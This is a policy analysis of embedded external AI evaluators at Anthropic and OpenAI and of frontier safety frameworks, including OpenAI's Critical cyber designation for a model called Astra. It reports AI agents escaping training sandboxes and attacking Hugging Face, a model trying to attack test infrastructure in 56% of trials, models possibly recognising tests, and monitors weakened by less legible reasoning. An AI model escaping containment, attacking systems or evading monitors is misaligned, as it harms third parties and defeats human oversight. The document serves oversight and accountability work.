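On 18 September, Anthropic announced its first embedded partner, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Many details of Faculty's role were still undecided. METR followed on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would study this material and tell the public what they concluded.

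Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators on the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those on the second get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators can challenge in public. Those on the third have similar publication rights and employee-like access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* notes that only METR has reached the third tier so far.

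OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table combines the terms reported for Anthropic with the terms OpenAI and Apollo published, which thezvi quotes at length.

| Evaluator and company | Task | People, time and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess the company's risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with company laptops, office space and roughly the internal access of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them |
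| Faculty at Anthropic | Test models and their safeguards, and assess alignment | At an early stage, with less access than METR | More limited rights than METR |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | First tier | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months. Relevant code and data, training results, checkpoints, and staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
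| METR at OpenAI | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI's standard practice, as it described it in October, is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose major redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks. Selected models, test results, safety documents and some researchers | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
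| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study the internal workings of models to monitor and debug training | Goodfire's researchers use its own software at OpenAI | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

METR's agreement with Anthropic is the closest to what Amodei promised. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News. But the ban on sharing information about architecture could matter, because a model's architecture, the basic design of its computation, can affect whether it reasons in words that people can read. If Anthropic adopted a design that made its models harder to monitor, METR might notice the effect in its tests without being able to find the cause.

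It is also unclear how narrow Anthropic's redactions will be. The heavy redactions in METR's November assessment of AI-driven research came from a broad right to remove any non-public information. METR found some of them hard to describe clearly without revealing their contents. However, METR had begun that work well before the October agreement, so the next report will be a better test of the new terms.

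OpenAI's terms have improved since the summer. In a pilot between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who had an escort on site and used a company device that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The two groups couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Apollo, by contrast, can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

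Apollo's terms include attestation, which is OpenAI's formal confirmation of something an employee has said. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, such as from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

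Such a rule makes sense because employees can be wrong and a report full of gossip would be worthless. But to ask for confirmation, Apollo has to tell the company roughly what it heard. With a short list of approved contacts, managers could probably guess who said it.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Much of the criticism of OpenAI's programme concerns access to its employees. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to them. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which makes Apollo a poor first contact for an employee who wants to report a problem discreetly.

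The narrow scope is at least as serious a problem. None of the four organisations has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which thezvi considers the primary function of an embedded evaluator. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it had agreed to a narrower one. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, citing the Hugging Face attack as an example. Given what had happened at OpenAI that summer, an outsider would most want to study such incidents.

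The programme is also short. Altman promised continuing access, while Transluce has six weeks and Apollo has four months.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said it was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

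The lack of a standard explains why the terms vary, but not why OpenAI's are so much narrower than its pledge. The critics were holding OpenAI to Altman's own words, and a month earlier Anthropic had given METR much broader access, also without a standard to follow. Anthropic had also said in September that there were no standards.

The promise of deeper access later is more substantial. OpenAI and Transluce plan to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions. METR may also carry out a broader review of OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not yet agreed on its scope. Nathan Calvin, who called METR's current scope extremely narrow, still thought the four projects were reasonable if OpenAI treats them as a first step.

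OpenAI could have defended the narrow scope more directly. Apollo is assessing four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' control, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Readers will be able to tell whether Apollo tested each one. A small team allowed to look at everything might try to cover too much and produce a vaguer report.

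That is a good reason to give evaluators specific questions, but not to prevent them from asking others. The staff who let the June evaluation continue didn't realise they had a serious problem, so OpenAI probably wouldn't have listed it as a topic for outsiders to investigate.

### The dismissal of three safety employees

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety and alignment. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni was also involved in it. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

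The ostensible reason, as thezvi summarises it, was that they had shared information inappropriately in the course of an outside collaboration on safety. All three dispute that they did anything improper. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, set out their side in a letter to the SSC and two other bodies at OpenAI:

- Korbak says that OpenAI was still developing its policies while the investigation was going on, and that he made every effort to follow them as they stood. He had needed to communicate closely with the investigators to build trust.
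- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning monitorable. He says he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had been able to read an executive's email for recruiting purposes, with permission. She says she asked for the access to end, that the IT department failed to remove it, and that she reported the problem within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message.

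They also deny being the source of a leak to The Information, a technology news site, about new AI architectures that might be harder to monitor. They say OpenAI never asked them about a rumour involving a board-level memo.

The reason thezvi gives fits Wang's account less well than the other two cases, because Wang's account concerns an executive's inbox rather than an outside organisation. The former employees have an obvious interest in their version, and OpenAI holds most of the records that could confirm or refute it. Whether they broke the company's rules remains disputed. The SSC is much better placed than any outsider to find out, provided it asks for the records themselves rather than a summary from management.

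The dismissed employees say that conduct which was normal in September became grounds for dismissal in October, and that colleagues now have to guess what is allowed. This complaint matters even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, because embedded evaluators rely on employees to be frank. Someone who has just seen METR's main contact lose his job may decide to answer evaluators' questions as briefly as possible. OpenAI could remove the uncertainty by publishing clear rules for employees who work with outside safety organisations, as the letter asks.

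Korbak and colleagues also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to restrict what evaluators could see. OpenAI did not end that work, and signed an agreement with METR about six weeks later. All three former employees regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge, which is closer to the fear about restricted access. But Balesni recalled that external auditors were already bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access in the week he left. That suggests the company wanted narrow terms before it dismissed anyone.

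### How independent the evaluators are

The argument for independence starts from the premise that an evaluator who needs something from a company has a reason to go easy on it. This can happen without any threat from the company, and the evaluator may not notice their own leniency. Readers can't easily notice it either, because they haven't seen the confidential evidence. An evaluator might need four things from a developer.

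Payment can compromise an evaluator's independence, because an evaluator that depends on a developer's fees may lose them after a harsh report. METR's *Featured Research* states that it accepts no compensation for its assessments, although companies give it free access to models. Anthropic has acknowledged that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluators.

Other business with a developer can give an evaluator a conflict of interest even if the assessment itself is free. Accenture, which makes money by helping companies use AI, set up a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to sell services based on Claude. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold its equity or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that it could plausibly pass that test, but a damning report on Claude would still be bad for a product it sells. Goodfire, which is evaluating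 OpenAI, was a possible acquisition. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned the idea down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, though thezvi also thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

The developer also selects its evaluators and can decide not to invite them back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Anthropic's tiers add to this pressure. The company says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after SecureBio's current review, so Anthropic will decide whether its own reviewer moves up a tier. Anthropic can reasonably want to see whether a new partner keeps secrets before sharing more, but it would be better if someone else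 made that decision.

Finally, an evaluator who hopes to work for the developer has a reason to avoid offending it. People already move between evaluators and developers. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI, and Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. There is nothing wrong with these moves, and neither of them seems to have become docile.

None of this proves that any evaluator has softened a finding. Evaluators also need to be believed, which gives them a reason to be tough, and METR publicly rejected part of Anthropic's argument in May. However, according to Reuters, METR and Redwood acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators influenced how they drafted and redacted their report on the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator therefore faces some of this pressure even if it takes no fees.

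#### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron until Enron collapsed in 2001, had all four ties to its client. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. Enron could replace Andersen as its auditor, and former Andersen accountants held senior finance jobs at Enron, including chief accounting officer.

Andersen was also embedded, with some of its staff working permanently in Enron's headquarters. They had access, and some people at the firm understood the problem. Carl Bass, one of its accounting specialists, objected to several of Enron's transactions, and Andersen took him off Enron matters in 2001 after the client complained. If an evaluator isn't independent, better access may only mean that more people know about a problem and keep quiet.

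One scandal can't establish how often these ties corrupt an audit, and many auditors with similar ties had no scandal like Enron. But the US Congress took the ties seriously enough to pass the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in 2002. The act banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and gave independent directors, not managers, the job of choosing the auditor. It also barred a firm from auditing a company if one of the company's top finance executives had recently worked on its audit for that firm. Companies still pay their auditors. A frontier developer could voluntarily copy the rule on selection by letting the SSC or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose the evaluators.

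#### Bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the supervision of large banks, where regulators station permanent examiners. In the US, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency does this at the biggest national banks. Its funding comes from compulsory fees on the banks it supervises, but a bank can't choose its examiners or withhold the fee because it dislikes their findings. Senior examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they have supervised.

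Overseers can be paid by the company they oversee as long as the company can't control the payment. Letting the company choose its overseer seems more dangerous. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal status, which moved it from the OCC to another regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for being softer. Countrywide nearly failed within a year, and Congress later abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision.

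Independent examiners can still miss serious problems. The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when the bank lost more than $6 billion on derivatives trades. Senate investigators found that the bank had left important information out of its reports to the OCC, and that the OCC had overlooked warning signs.

METR is in a weaker position than those bank examiners in most respects. It can't fine Anthropic or order it to change anything, and it has access because Anthropic agreed to it. Its one advantage is that it can publish its findings. Bank examiners' reports are mostly confidential, so depositors and investors rarely learn what the examiners found.

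### Staff and money

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicted that METR's team would spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents, and pointed out that large banks get whole teams of examiners.

The comparison with banks is less unfavorable to Anthropic after adjusting for company size. Anthropic had about 3,000 employees in December 2025 (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*). If it has since doubled in size, it has one METR evaluator for every 1,000 employees. JPMorgan had around 260,000 employees in 2012, or about 4,000 for each of the OCC's resident examiners. Many JPMorgan employees worked in ordinary branches, though, and the examiners had decades of rules and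 procedures to guide them.

Krell is right about the volume of material, most of which now comes from AI models rather than employees. Six people each reading one transcript a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 450 years to read the roughly 481 million transcripts that Anthropic scanned for security incidents. Evaluators therefore have to work from samples or use AI agents to do much of the reading, and the investigators of the Hugging Face attack said such agents were often unreliable. Hiring 60 people instead of six wouldn't change this much, but it would let METR follow up many more suspicious cases.

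Money is becoming less of a constraint. In late 2025, METR (2025) sought about $5 million for each of its main areas of work for 2026, including assessing risks at AI companies. By August 2026 it had commitments of about $71 million. Finding people with the right skills is harder, particularly if developers insist that nobody work at two of them at once. METR now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so such a rule would force it to keep separate teams.

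According to Anthropic, it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over the next five years. This could train many of the evaluators the field lacks. But the biggest investors in independent evaluation would then be a company under evaluation and a consultancy that sells services based on that company's products. Anthropic could reduce this conflict of interest by paying its share into a fund run by an independent body, which would choose the evaluators and set their pay.

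## A single safety framework for development and monitoring

Outside evaluators can check whether a company follows its safety rules only if they know what the rules are. By November 2026 OpenAI had spread its rules across two frameworks, a set of training guidelines, and several blog posts, although its board committee had recommended a single framework two years earlier.

A "single" framework can mean three things:

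- All of a company's teams follow one process, so that researchers, security staff and policy staff don't each apply their own rules.
- One process covers a model from training through internal deployment to release and monitoring.
- All frontier developers follow common rules.

The 2024 recommendation covered both OpenAI's teams and the whole life of a model. OpenAI said it had already reorganised its research, safety and policy teams to bring them closer together. Covering a model's whole life is harder, because the dangers and the useful safeguards change from one stage to the next. Rules shared between companies need the agreement of competitors or a government.

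### How a safety framework works

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and a developer first tried one that September. Twelve companies later had one. OpenAI published its first version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), that December and replaced it with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025. The later version works roughly as follows, with biological weapons as the example:

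1. **Name a risk.** OpenAI tracks a risk if AI could plausibly cause thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The danger must also be measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. Three areas qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.
2. **Set capability thresholds.** A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or could make a biological threat from start to finish without human help.
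3. **Test.** Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses. They can follow up with slower studies, such as laboratory trials. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound, since better tools may bring out more ability later.
4. **Apply safeguards.** For each way the harm could happen, staff choose a safeguard and a way to measure how well it works. They might train the model to refuse, monitor users, or restrict access to people they trust.
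5. **Decide.** The Safety Advisory Group reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides. The SSC can review the decision and the board can reverse it.
6. **Monitor.** If staff find evidence that a safeguard isn't working, they reassess it.

A model rated High needs strong security while OpenAI develops it, and safeguards against misuse before release. One rated Critical needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. This part of the framework comes closest to covering a model's whole lifecycle.

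The weakest step is the decision, because OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but doesn't define how much risk may remain. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, calls the 2025 version clearer than the old one and much better for including the risk of misaligned models inside the company. But it criticizes the framework for not stating how confident OpenAI has to be in its safeguards, and says it therefore "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is serious because a company could follow every step and still release almost anything it considered safe enough.

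### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

GPT-6 Astra was the framework's hardest test so far. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. In early August, after a few days of tests, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tightened its controls on networks, tools and model weights, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

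By 1 September it had enough evidence to designate Astra as Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several tests:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks.
- OpenAI worried that material from that benchmark had got into Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws along the way.
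- Experts set Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system. It built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox when the browser opened a file. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, but the published examples come from a browser engine, a browser and an operating system. OpenAI therefore seems to have applied its definition cautiously. It could probably have argued for weeks that Astra was still only High, and it deserves credit for not doing so.

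The evidence that the safeguards were good enough is less convincing. In tests designed to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. The safeguards therefore depend heavily on separate filters to catch the roughly one in 12 requests that Astra didn't refuse.

OpenAI also used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its job, as the agents had in July. Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. This is a big improvement, but both results come from a simulation, and Astra may have recognised it as a test. The monitors are also a weaker backup, because Astra's written reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour.

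Restricting access was a sensible response to these doubts. However, OpenAI warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

#### Whether OpenAI followed its own rule

For a Critical model, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had no such standard in April 2025, but it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical.

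OpenAI halted only part of its development in August. Axios reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards. Some training and testing of Astra continued under stricter controls, and OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. On 18 August it had said it would revise the Preparedness Framework, but *Path to Astra* judged the model ready for release under that framework without mentioning a revision.

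The rule on Critical models arguably applied even before OpenAI was sure that a model had reached that level. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes how the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, and it would be odd to drop that caution at the most dangerous level.

A better defence is that OpenAI complied with the rule, or nearly did. The rule lets development continue once the company has specified adequate safeguards, and in August OpenAI set stricter requirements and paused work that fell short of them. But the framework doesn't require OpenAI to publish its Critical standard, and *Path to Astra* describes the safeguards without stating the standard they had to meet. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI set a standard and then met it, or decided what it was willing to do and then called that sufficient.

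### How OpenAI's documents fit together

OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements, and calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The two overlap a lot. For example, the governance framework's highest tier for cyberattacks has almost the same wording as the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold.

The two frameworks define severe harm differently. The governance framework covers a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. An attack that killed 200 people would therefore fall under only the governance framework, unless it also did enormous economic damage.

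The two frameworks also differ on manipulation. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework because it didn't fit the definition of severe harm. A year later OpenAI included harmful manipulation in the governance framework, but it called its approach exploratory and gave no fully developed tiers.

| Document | What it covers | Who approves or oversees it | What it leaves open |
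|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Severe harm from models OpenAI plans to release, and from significant internal agents | The chief executive decides on the Safety Advisory Group's advice. The SSC oversees | The standard for Critical models, and how far it covers research prototypes |
| Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Legal duties on cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control | The legal department runs the process for changes. The SSC and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee material ones | Most internal use |
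| Changes after the Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | Isolation and monitoring during training and testing | OpenAI announced them without naming who approved them | How they fit into either framework |
| Guidelines for safety cases, September 2026 | Reinforcement learning runs | Senior leaders, each with a veto | Internal deployment and release |
| Reviews between stages, November 2026 | The move from research to internal deployment, and from there to release | The Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions and the SSC "may" oversee them | When those bodies must be involved |

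Neither framework gives the SSC the approval that OpenAI promised in 2024.

In August 2026, OpenAI extended its safety rules to an earlier part of a model's life. Before the attack on Hugging Face, it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and large training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and all tests in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the changes were part of a broader tightening of standards and not simply a reaction to the breach. That may be true, but the agents did use a gap in the old rules.

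The Preparedness Framework arguably covered this situation already. For models that are High in cybersecurity, as Sol was, it requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". The framework doesn't define that term, so it is unclear whether it applied to the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI was running in July. If it did, OpenAI needed those safeguards and they failed. If the run was only a test, the main rule meant to prevent the company's most public safety failure didn't cover it.

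#### Safety cases for training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that safety-critical industries used safety cases long before anyone applied them to AI. In a safety case for an AI model, the argument is usually that the model can't do the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that the model is unlikely to try. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, it gave up the argument that the model can't carry out serious cyberattacks, so it has to rely on the other two.

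OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, called safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Training would stop unless the team could show that it was safe enough to continue, whereas under a capability threshold it continues until a test shows that the model has become dangerous.

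*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes a process in which another employee challenges the team's safety case. The employee writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses and estimates the risk separately, and the team must respond. The documents then go to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any of whom can veto the run. The SSC can see the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check it. If somebody later discovers a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new software flaw, OpenAI must start a plan to pause every affected run.

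These rules would have been useful in May 2026, when agents in training first reached the internet. In a safety case for that run, staff would have had to argue that the sandboxes worked. The escape would have disproved that argument, and staff would have needed a new one before continuing. This would have worked only if the people who noticed the escape had told the people responsible for the safety case, and that kind of communication failed that summer.

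The guidelines also give safety staff more authority over training than over release. The head of safety can veto a training run, but under the Preparedness Framework the chief executive can release a finished model against the Safety Advisory Group's advice, or without hearing it. It is hard to see why safety staff should lose their veto at release. There is a case for being stricter about training, when nobody knows yet how the model will behave, but a release exposes far more people to the model.

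OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. In September the company was still putting the guidelines into practice and writing a framework for them. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi wasn't sure they would be enough but thought full implementation would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of where it was.

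By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. These steps are the closest OpenAI has come to one process for a model's whole life cycle. They would be more useful to evaluators if OpenAI turned them into a binding framework that specified when each review must happen and who must approve the result.

### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

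Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on published plans for improving safety and on regular risk reports, such as those METR has reviewed.

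The main argument for the change is that a pause by one careful company doesn't stop the others. The pause might even make things worse, because the careful company would lose its influence and the least careful ones would set the pace of development. There is also some merit in a company openly withdrawing a promise it no longer expects to keep.

But people valued the old commitment because it would bind Anthropic when stopping was expensive. The new condition depends on Anthropic having a significant lead, which no company has when several are close together. Anthropic therefore has the least reason to pause when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it is far enough ahead. In late September, thezvi thought Anthropic had a clear enough lead to hold back its next large models.

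Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, and said the delay was unrelated to any security incident. So in 2026 OpenAI only partly halted despite its written rule to halt, while Anthropic delayed training even though it had dropped its promise to pause. Two cases are too few to prove much, but they suggest that a company's circumstances predict its pauses better than its framework does.

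The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses Critical Capability Levels, which are similar to OpenAI's thresholds. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model. The company extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up AI research. A company that applied safety cases both to training, as OpenAI's guidelines do, and to the use of finished models, as Google DeepMind does, would cover most of a model's life.

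### Grading the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria. The researchers, most of whom worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, took their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a score, quotations and suggested improvements for each company on each criterion.

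Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
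| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The study found several gaps that almost all the companies share:

- Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.
- Most scored close to zero for looking for risks that nobody had thought of yet.
- For loss of control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do, not safeguards they would apply.
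- Important steps, such as pausing development, often depended on phrases like "may consider", and it wasn't clear who had the final say.
- Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors.

Vague limits on acceptable risk are probably the most damaging of these, because other promises depend on them. For example, OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" risk, but an auditor can't establish that it has broken this promise without first deciding how much risk is too much.

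There are reasonable objections to the study's method. The researchers acknowledge that they graded documents rather than practice, checked whether commitments exist rather than how good they are, and used judgement in scoring. One of them, Siméon Campos, is also the lead author of the proposal that supplied the benchmark, so SaferAI was partly measuring companies against its own idea of good practice. Aviation's rules also grew out of decades of accidents, so a young industry was bound to compare poorly. Stelling and colleagues accept that the low scores may be natural at this stage.

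Most of these objections don't undermine the comparison with best practice, because it uses only commitments that at least one AI company has already made. A company can't easily call a commitment unrealistic when a competitor has made it. Companies have the most room to improve in governance, where they could copy established practice from other industries without solving any new scientific problem.

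Some of the scores are already out of date. Anthropic ranked first with a policy that it has since rewritten, and OpenAI has added most of the documents described above. The researchers had already noticed some companies weakening their commitments without explaining why. Anthropic then dropped its pause in February, although it did explain its decision.

### Clauses that let a developer follow its rivals down

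Several of the frameworks in the study measure risk relative to competitors, and OpenAI's is unusually explicit about it. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards in a risk area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

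The reasoning is clearest for misuse. If a rival releases a model that will help anybody make a known biological weapon, people who want that help will use the rival's model. Strict filters at OpenAI would then stop few criminals while still inconveniencing honest scientists.

The condition about staying ahead of the rival still allows a large drop in protection. If OpenAI's filters stopped 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 50%, OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be more protective. Other companies with a similar clause could do the same, and the least careful developer would set the standard for all of them. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but each company would judge only its own contribution, and small increases from five companies can add up to a large one.

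The reasoning fails almost completely for containment. If a rival's agents break into other people's servers, that doesn't make it safer for OpenAI's agents to do the same, because the harms add up. The clause would be easier to defend if it covered only misuse, where a criminal can switch from one model to another.

The duty to announce a change is the best part of the clause, because governments and customers would at least learn that OpenAI had weakened its safeguards. But OpenAI would have to know a good deal about its rival's safeguards to confirm anything rigorously, and companies publish little about how well their safeguards work.

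### Common rules for all developers

Such clauses exist because each company fears being the only careful one. OpenAI has described its autumn pause as an example, since it gave up time to competitors without knowing whether they applied comparable standards. Common rules would address this fear, because a careful company would lose much less by stopping if every company had to meet the same conditions before continuing.

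Common thresholds would also let outsiders compare companies. The same progress can cross one developer's threshold but not another's. METR estimated Anthropic's recent speed-up at 1.9 times and thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. One of OpenAI's two tests for Critical self-improvement is progress at five times the speed of 2024, sustained for several months. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because their starting points differ, but a speed-up like Anthropic's appears to fall well short of OpenAI's threshold.

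The best argument against common rules is that nobody knows enough to write good ones yet. OpenAI has abandoned parts of its own approach within a few years. In 2025 it dropped its "low" and "medium" risk levels because staff didn't really use them, and it called its previous way of checking safeguards "flawed". A company can correct such mistakes by publishing a new version of its framework, but an industry standard changes more slowly, especially if some members benefit from the mistake.

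OpenAI's latest proposal illustrates the danger. Around the start of December 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed capability limits. They favoured basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, together with other tests. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A limit based on perplexity alone could have missed much of the progress since o1. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.

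The other objection is that companies face different risks. A rule requiring developers to monitor users would be useless for a company that publishes its weights, because it has to make the model itself safe before release. A rule strict enough for that company might be needlessly severe for one that keeps its weights private. These differences are a good reason not to prescribe the same safeguards for everyone, but they don't justify each company having its own definition of a dangerous model, since a biological weapon is equally dangerous whichever model helped to make it.

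Common definitions and standards of evidence therefore look like the best place to start. Companies could agree on what counts as a Critical cyber capability, how to test for it, and what they must publish when a model reaches it, and still choose different safeguards. Mistakes in a definition are also easier to correct than mistakes in the design of a data centre. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI similarly calling for "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" and agreed baselines for technical safeguards.

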